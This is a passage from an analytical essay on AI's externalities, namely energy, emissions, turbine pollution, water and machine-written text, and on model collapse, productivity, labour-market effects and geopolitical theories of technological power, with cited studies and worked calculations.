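AI can also do harm without an attacker or an accident. Economists use the term externality for harm that a business imposes on others while keeping the income, such as factory smoke that neighbours breathe. Data centres impose similar harm by burning fuel, and machine-written text can waste other people's attention. Suppose an article costs one cent to generate, earns two cents from advertising, and wastes ten seconds for each of a hundred readers. The publisher gains a cent and the readers lose about 17 minutes in total. The publisher has an incentive to repeat this a million times, so the harm can grow even if the model doesn't improve.

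In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) compares LLMs to coal power. Some opponents of a coal plant worry about the soot on their street, and others worry about the climate decades from now. He argues that the two groups should be allies. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, thinks most of the harms he lists would remain if another kind of AI replaced LLMs.

### Electricity and carbon

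Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030.

These growth rates allow a rough estimate of AI's share. Total consumption rose by about 70 TWh in 2025. If AI-focused centres caused the whole rise, they used about 210 TWh that year. If consumption by other data centres grew by 5%, the AI-focused ones used about 165 TWh, a third of the total. Under this second assumption, they would use about 500 TWh in 2030, roughly half of that year's total.

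To convert electricity into emissions, we need the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives a world average of 435 grams in 2025 and forecasts 360 grams in 2030. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, so

2025: 485 billion kWh × 0.435 kg = 211 million tonnes

2030: 950 billion kWh × 0.360 kg = 342 million tonnes

Electricity use nearly doubles, but emissions rise by only 62% because the grid gets cleaner. By the same calculation, emissions from AI-focused data centres would grow from about 72 million to 180 million tonnes. The IEA projects a slower rise for all data centres, with emissions doubling to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. This implies about 175 million tonnes today, so data centres probably use cleaner power than the world average. My calculation is simple, but I see no reason in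 either figure to expect AI to dominate global emissions this decade.

Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in the United States than worldwide. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843 TWh), or 11.8%. The central estimate for 2030 is two-thirds of the IEA's world total, up from less than half in 2024. Smith and colleagues base their forecast on the equipment that companies are likely to install and don't model shortages of grid power, while the IEA thinks bottlenecks make the fastest growth less likely. The American forecast may therefore overstate actual electricity use.

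World averages can also hide the effect of new demand on a particular grid. Data centres accounted for about half the growth in American electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Emissions from American power stations rose 4.3% that year because they burned more coal. Data centres probably contributed to that rise, but these two figures aren't enough to determine how much.

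### Efficiency against growth in use

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query. Replacing a query with an agent task that uses 1,000 times as much energy cancels three years of tenfold gains. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, despite large efficiency gains.

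AI could also save energy elsewhere, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects all data centres to use in 2030. Its April 2025 report on energy and AI estimates that AI could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, far more than data centres are likely to emit.

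These savings depend on companies overcoming a lack of digital skills and poor access to data, whereas the data centres are already running. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The potential saving is about 3% of final energy consumption, so growth could cancel most or all of it. In the agency's analysis, energy policy matters more than either effect. The savings are a good reason to use AI in heating or freight, but they don't offset a chatbot's emissions, because many of the savings come from small specialised programs that would work without the chatbot.

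### Gas turbines beside a data centre

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers burn gas on site. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis gets much of its power from turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. By July 2026 the turbines had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. These gases also help form ozone and fine particles in the air.

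Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from April to July 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years, and subtracted changes in a reference area 10 to 20 kilometres away. Nitrogen dioxide within five kilometres of the turbines had risen by about 49%, the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase, two-thirds of them in Tennessee and 76% Black. The nearest working government monitor for the gas is 25 kilometres away.

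Qiang and colleagues used turbine models and operating records to calculate average emissions of 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated a much higher rate of 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour from the shape of the plume in satellite images taken between March and August.

The turbines' hours of operation can't explain the whole gap. Most of them lack selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Units without SCR had an average capacity of about 934 megawatts during the second team's measurements. Even running constantly at full power, they would have emitted only about 430 kilograms an hour at Qiang and colleagues' rate. So either the turbines are much dirtier than their specifications and tests of similar units suggest, or the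 satellite method overstates emissions. Gauld and colleagues had multiplied their raw result by 1.78 because their method underestimated the known emissions of seven power plants. Both papers are preprints, and the disagreement is unresolved, but both found a large local increase.

Using the lower emissions figure, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, over 80% of them outside Mississippi. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure would mean about 18 a year. These estimates cover only particles formed from nitrogen oxides, so they leave out childhood asthma and ozone. The number of deaths is small nationally but serious for one site, especially since SCR on the remaining turbines would prevent about 88% of them.

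Over a turbine's first year, the health benefits of selective catalytic reduction (SCR) cover only about 18% of its cost, but over 30 years they are worth about one and a half times its cost. Mississippi approved the turbines as temporary equipment, so an evaluation of one short stay finds SCR too expensive, although the turbine may run elsewhere for decades. If Mississippi counted only the benefits to its own residents, SCR would recover less than a third of its cost even over 30 years, because most of the benefits go to people outside the state.

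The turbines' legality is also disputed. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported in July that 59 turbines had no federal air permits. Civil rights groups have sued, while the company and Mississippi's regulator argue that mobile turbines are exempt if they are on site only temporarily. Gauld and colleagues' estimate is 19 times the limit in the permit for a permanent plant on the site, but that permit covers different turbines, all with SCR, so the ratio doesn't settle the legal dispute.

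Evidence from the older Colossus 1 site is weaker. University of Memphis researchers, writing in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, calculated that the turbines would raise fine particles nearby by about 1%, and satellite data showed no significant change. Their model used the company's reported emissions, and the follow-up ground measurements lasted two days. A University of Tennessee analysis, reported by Chow (2025) in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3%, but peaks right beside the site had risen by 79%. Data centres don't necessarily cause severe local pollution, and a yearly average can miss short periods of bad air.

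### Water

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that American data centres would consume 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030 if they used as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. That is 4% to 7% of the water that customers of public water systems evaporate or otherwise don't return.

Peak water demand is a bigger problem than the yearly total. On the hottest day, a data centre often needs six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. A site that averages one million gallons a day may therefore need pipes and treatment works that can handle six million and stand partly idle for the rest of the year. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, or 227 to 604 million if they cut water use by 10% every year. New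 York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. A data centre in Newton County, Georgia, asked for six million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's surplus.

Pacific Institute (2026) reports that data centres are spreading into rural and water-scarce parts of the United States. Developers can avoid evaporation by cooling with air, but that takes more electricity. At one site planned in Louisiana, evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand by 25% to 35% compared with air cooling. Power stations also use water. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) gives an average water consumption of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour for plants that make electricity from heat. If such plants supplied all 649 TWh that American data centres may use in 2030, they would consume about 305 billion gallons, around three to five times as much as the data centres themselves.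 Wind and solar power would reduce this. Estimates that include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs are much higher, which explains a lot of the disagreement over AI's water use.

### How much text machines write

The best-known estimate for the web comes from Graphite, a company that helps websites rank in search results. In 2025 it ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, published since 2020. By November 2024, the detector classified about half of new articles as mostly machine-written, and the share then levelled off. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. If p is the true share of machine-written articles, a measured share of 50% means

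0.994p + 0.042(1 − p) = 0.50

which gives a p of 48%. The correction is small as long as those error rates hold, but they may not hold for newer models or for text that people have edited.

Estimates of how much new text is AI-generated depend heavily on whether they count text that is only partly AI-written. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but its detector classified only 2.5% as entirely machine-written. Russell and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9% of articles in American newspapers that summer.

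Researchers can estimate how much of the text in scientific papers is AI-generated without judging individual authors. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) compared word frequencies in real papers with those in known human and AI text. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.88% of sentences in new papers, a mixture with 22% AI text would explain it. Using many words, the study estimated that models had written or substantially changed about 22% of sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. In tests on mixtures of known composition, the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

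Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became common, such as "delves". They concluded that LLMs had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The figure is a minimum because the method misses AI text without these words, though some authors may have picked up the words from other people's writing. The study cannot distinguish papers with invented results from good papers whose authors wanted help with English.

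### Readers, reviewers and search

Most readers can't filter out machine-written text themselves. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 4,600 people to tell AI-written profiles from human-written ones on dating, professional and rental sites, and they were right about half the time. Search engines limit exposure better. Graphite found that machines had written about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's results, far below their share of new articles, so much machine-written text sits on pages that few people visit.

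Reviewers can't ignore the papers they receive in the same way. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) reports that scientists who adopted LLMs went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv, a large preprint site, and over 50% more on two other such sites. Researchers working in a foreign language benefited most. Sophisticated writing used to go with a better chance of publication, but among AI-assisted papers it went with a worse one, so reviewers lost a quick, if unfair, clue to which papers deserved attention.

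Some reviewers now use AI as well. Pangram, which sells detection software, classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, as entirely AI-generated. Reviewers' use of AI may affect which papers are accepted. Latona and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier ICLR and found that borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

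The volunteers behind curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, had a similar problem. They paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and in mid-2025 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that a fifth of reports were worthless AI text. Each of these took minutes to generate and could occupy several people for hours. Only about 5% of all reports that year described a real flaw. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026, so honest researchers lost them too.

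AI answers may also reduce the supply of human writing. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the searches of 900 Americans, who clicked on a result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one, though the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, activity fell about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was less available (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024). People got answers faster by asking ChatGPT privately, but this left fewer public answers for others to find or for developers to train models on.

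### Model collapse

If language models train on web text partly written by earlier models, mistakes and omissions could build up from one model to the next. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token passage and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of about the same size. They trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on that dataset, used it to generate the next one, and repeated the process.

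When the researchers kept none of the original articles, the models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from about 20 to 28, so the typical probability a model gave the right token fell from about one in 20 to one in 28. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

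Rare content disappears first because each generation learns from a finite sample. Suppose a fact appears once in a million documents, and a model that reproduces frequencies perfectly writes a million new ones. The chance that the fact appears in none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Once a rare fact is lost, later generations of models cannot learn it. After ten rounds, the chance of loss rises to about 84%, while a fact that started with 100 copies would almost certainly survive. Real models lose rare material faster because they usually favour probable text.

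But developers don't throw away the old web each time they train a model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. When small transformers trained only on the previous model's stories, loss rose with every generation. When each new batch joined the original data and all earlier batches, loss stayed about level. They also proved the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. With replacement, the error after n generations is n times the original error. With accumulation, it is at most

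1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds 1.65.

Accumulating data requires more computation for each new model because the dataset keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept all the data but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance got worse gradually instead of collapsing. A more pessimistic theoretical analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) found that even 1% of poor synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its dataset grew. They also call this collapse, although it is very different from a model's output degenerating into unrelated text.

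*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025), the largest practical study, trained more than 1,000 models and found that the kind of synthetic text matters. With a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch did worse, and showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't show what happens over many generations.

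A sudden collapse of frontier models looks unlikely as long as developers keep older human text and choose new text carefully. A slow loss of rare knowledge is more plausible, especially knowledge of events since 2023, which no archive from before ChatGPT covers. Small languages and obscure subjects are most at risk because they had few human-written pages to begin with.

### What better models would change

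Larger training runs use more electricity, but training accounts for only a minority of AI's electricity use, so growth will depend mostly on how many people use AI and how long its tasks run. Better models can increase both. Carlini points out that electricity is typically a small part of a data centre's cost, probably under 10%, so a company with more valuable models can afford to outbid households for power. The IEA, however, says that new demand doesn't always raise prices, and can lower them where a grid has spare capacity.

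| Harm | What makes it grow | Likely effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and carbon | Larger training runs, wider use and longer tasks | Less energy per task, but more tasks worth running |
| Turbine exhaust | Rapid construction without pollution controls | Little; SCR and grid connections matter more |
| Peak water demand | More data centres with evaporative cooling | Little; the choice of site and cooling matters more |
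| False statements in published text | Use without checking | Fewer errors per page, but readers may check less |
| Overloaded reviewers | Cheap submissions | Uncertain; better reports, but also more of them |
| Loss of rare content | More machine-written text and discarded human data | Slower loss per generation, but harder filtering |

The outcome in the uncertain row depends mostly on who uses the model. In September 2025, while curl was still receiving many worthless reports, a security researcher used AI tools to find flaws and checked the results before sending them. Curl's volunteers fixed dozens of real bugs he reported.

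## Economic reorganisation

A company can install a new technology in a week and still take years to benefit from it, because much of the benefit comes from changing how people work. Economists often illustrate this with the electrification of American factories.

### Old factories with new motors

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners put the machines that needed the most power nearest the shaft, regardless of the order of the work, and stacked workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882. When factory owners began to buy electric motors, many just replaced the steam engine with one big motor. They saved some fuel, but the shafts, belts, building and most of the work stayed the same.

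The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this often required a new factory, so owners whose old factories still worked had good reason to wait. The economic historian Paul David calculated in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity rose unusually fast in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened. David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of motors.

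Narayanan compares AI to electrification in his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, he and Kapoor expect the path from a new AI method to products, widespread use and reorganised work to take decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, total labour productivity would rise by less than 1%.

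A better model doesn't remove the obstacles at the later stages. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay in replacing it are obvious.

Software doesn't need a new building, though, and a developer can deliver an improved model to millions of users overnight. Second Thoughts suggests two more reasons why AI might spread faster. It may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas people had to rearrange jobs around earlier machines. Start-ups built around AI could also take business from companies that adapt slowly. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, similarly argues that AI could compress decades of change at work into a few years.

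### A forecast of small gains

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He first circulated the calculation in 2024. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy:

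productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested labour savings of about 27%. Since labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of a task, the total saving was about 14.4%. The result is

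0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade.

Both inputs have aged. The savings came from tools much weaker than today's, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied the same framework to a wider range of occupations, with adoption modelled on the commercial web and cloud computing. Larger inputs change the answer a lot:

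| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% (every exposed task) | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.1% |

American labour productivity has grown by roughly 1.5% a year since the mid-2000s. Against that background, the gain in the first row would be too small to detect in official statistics, but the gain in the last row would be easy to see. No row requires AI to do new kinds of work, so the gains differ mostly because of assumptions about adoption and reliability.

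The model also omits new products, faster scientific research and any reorganisation of work. Applied to a factory in 1900, it would have included the saved fuel but not the new layout. It also omits pollution and the time that displaced workers spend looking for new jobs, both of which would reduce the estimated gain. The formula is reliable only for small changes, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain, as it does in Anthropic's research. If AI made a fifth of all work free, output could rise by at most 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25).

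### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. According to Employ America, 3.7% said yes in September 2023. By 2026 the figure was far higher, but *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so part of the rise may come from the wording. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years.

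The survey counts a company as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for help or the whole business depends on it. Researchers studying how much AI changes output have mostly looked at programmers, whose work leaves detailed records.

### More code, slightly more software

Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company trials with 4,867 developers, some of whom got an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The assistant was an early one, however, so the trials can't show what happens when a company adapts to newer tools.

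*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues have accepted. The company did not limit AI use. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose about 12% when a developer started, then kept growing with use. The company approached its target in April 2026. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the added changes were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

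Ten months is far shorter than forty years, but He and colleagues consider the company close to ideal for AI and treat its gains as an upper bound on what others could expect. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gain was concentrated in code projects begun since 2022 and barely appeared in older ones, much as motors helped new factories most.

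Code review did not keep pace. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated checks soon covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure doesn't count flaws that nobody has found yet.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether extra code becomes software that people use. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

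The comparison should exclude the most independent agents. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, because the agents can't release software. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

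output = [½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the human effort that turns it into a product, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the company also doubled its capacity for review and release, output would reach 2.27 times its original level. After a point, better code generation adds almost nothing until someone reorganises the later steps or AI learns to do them.

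More apps reached the main app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be more useful because the company already has a use for the software.

### Young workers and two possible causes

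In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for job losses in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

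They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Companies were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

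*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries (Fortune, 2026). The paper argues that it is premature to blame AI for this decline, because the occupations most exposed to AI are also those that moved to remote work. Remote work is another possible explanation, since companies may hesitate to hire beginners who won't work alongside colleagues in person.

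The timing supports them. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. A New York Fed analysis cited in the same article found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

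Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had diverged from that in the least exposed fifth by about 18 percentage points. Accounting for remote work reduced this gap to 15 points, while accounting for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9. Accounting for both, along with exposure to interest rates, reduced it to 8 points, small enough that chance could explain it. Education may be the real cause, or AI may have more effect on occupations with many graduates because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

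Remote work explains the start of the decline better than ChatGPT does, since the decline began before ChatGPT's release. It explains less of why the gap kept widening into 2026. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* combines the two explanations. Remote work split junior jobs into separate written tasks, which are easy to hand to a language model. If that is right, statistically controlling for remote work could also remove some of AI's effect.

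The payroll study may also miss new jobs, because its main sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, which separates existing firms from new ones in American data since 1978, argues that job losses appear before job creation.

### Checking, training and trust

An unreliable system can save time and still leave a lot of work. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With AI, it takes 10 minutes to explain the task and 20 to check the result, and one report in four is so bad that the employee has to start again. The average time is

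10 + 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 45 minutes

Reducing failures to one in twenty brings this down to 33 minutes. If the AI never failed, but nobody could be sure of that, the report would still take 30 minutes, 20 of them spent checking. An employer who wants further savings has to cut the checking. This may already be happening in software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research finding that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code, and other research finding that many AI-written changes received no review.

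Checking also takes experience, and people usually get it by doing the junior work that AI now does. For example, if 40 of a profession's 1,000 senior members retire each year and half of all trainees eventually become senior, employers need to hire 80 trainees a year. If they hire only 60, about ten years later only 30 people a year will be ready to replace the 40 who retire. Each employer saves money immediately, but the shortage appears years later and affects the whole profession. Employers that train people also risk losing them to those that don't.

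AI could reduce this problem by helping beginners learn. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped novices much more than experienced staff, partly by passing on the methods of the best workers. Companies could also keep their junior teams and ask them for deeper analysis. But novices who give better answers with an assistant have not necessarily learned to recognise a bad answer.

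Where customers can't judge quality, poor work can drive out good work even if the poor work is a bad bargain. Suppose a careful translation costs $100 to produce and is worth $150 to the client, while a careless machine translation costs $5 and is worth $60. A client who can't tell them apart, and knows that 70% of sellers use the machine, will pay at most

0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = $87

Careful translators can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave or start using the machine too. The client loses a service worth $50 more than it cost. Reputations, guarantees and independent checks can prevent this, so large clients are less exposed than people who buy a translation once.

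Some markets have moved in this direction. Demirer and colleagues cite research which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell, and a study which found that AI images crowded out existing suppliers on a stock-image site. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21% between 2023 and 2025. Many buyers may have knowingly chosen something cheaper that was good enough, so these findings don't show that buyers were deceived.

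### If investment collapses

If the four largest technology companies halved the investment they plan for 2026, demand would fall by about $360 billion, a little over 1% of American output. Part of the loss would fall on Asia, which supplies many of the chips. Builders, electricians and equipment makers would lose work first. Building data centres employs more people than running them, since finished ones need few staff.

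Falling share prices could do as much damage. If American households lost $10 trillion on their shares and cut spending by three cents per dollar lost, a figure within the usual range of estimates, consumer demand would fall by another $300 billion. Lenders would lose money too, particularly those who financed chips for an AI developer that could no longer pay to rent them. When the internet boom ended, the Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, and American unemployment rose from about 4% to about 6% by 2003.

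People kept using the internet after the dot-com crash. Telecommunications companies had laid far more cable than they could fill, and later businesses used it cheaply. An AI bust would similarly leave behind trained models, buildings and power connections. A buyer who got a bankrupt company's data centre at a fraction of its cost could charge less for running models on it. This benefit would fade sooner than it did with the cables, which remained useful for decades, because AI chips become outdated within several years.

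AI use would therefore probably survive a bust better than AI research. Developers that depend on new investment might raise prices, withdraw unprofitable products or close, and the largest training runs would be hard to finance. Customers could move to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Some jobs might disappear faster in a bust. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the 1980s the United States had lost routine jobs mostly in and around recessions, when companies have to cut costs. A manager who has put off reorganising a department around AI may do it with existing models when revenue falls.

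### Who gains from cheap models

If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Suppose a model saves an accounting firm $5,000 a month and its developer charges $1,000. If the firm switches to a rival's equally good model for $100, it keeps $4,900. Once other accountants use the same models, clients can demand lower fees, and most of the saving goes to the clients. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War.

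Customers would receive some of the gain from AI, though not equally, and the rest would go to owners of whatever remains scarce, such as a trusted brand, private data, a power connection or the right to sign an audit. Experienced workers whose judgement AI can't replace could earn more, while those who did only the work that became cheap would earn less. The Centre for Future Generations expects the winners to be those who build and control AI infrastructure. That is more likely if chips and power stay scarce than if a bust leaves a surplus of both.

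Developers can charge more than the commodity price as long as their models are noticeably better. The cost of running the best models has risen even as older abilities got cheaper, so the market could divide. Most firms would use cheap models for routine work, and a few would pay a lot for the best model where small improvements are very valuable, as in drug research or trading. If progress stalled, competitors would catch up and that premium would shrink, which would hurt the developers' investors but benefit almost all of their customers.

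## Geopolitical change

If rivals can match a leading model within months, the country that produced it may gain little lasting power. That depends on how technology turns into power, for which there are two main theories.

### Two theories of technological power

In one theory, the first state with a sufficiently capable AI system gains a lead that no other state can reverse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The system might design new weapons, disable an enemy's computers, or improve itself faster than anyone could follow.

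The closest historical comparison doesn't favour this theory. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or from testing its own bomb in August 1949. AI differs from atomic bombs, though, in that it may help design better versions of itself.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sets out the other theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, gives the most power to the state that spreads it through its whole economy. Spreading it takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many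 industries and became more productive. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American companies adopted computers more widely.

Ding has only three main cases, including Britain's industrial revolution, so it is hard to rule out other causes, such as the huge American home market. His theory also concerns economic strength over decades, so it doesn't rule out a sudden military advantage.

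A government that expects a decisive system should concentrate chips and talent in a few laboratories, guard their secrets and keep rivals from catching up. If progress is steady and no such system arrives, the government will have spent a lot on a model that others soon match. Ding's theory suggests spending more on training workers and on helping hospitals, factories and small firms use existing models. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 takes a similar approach, with a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and devices by 2027.

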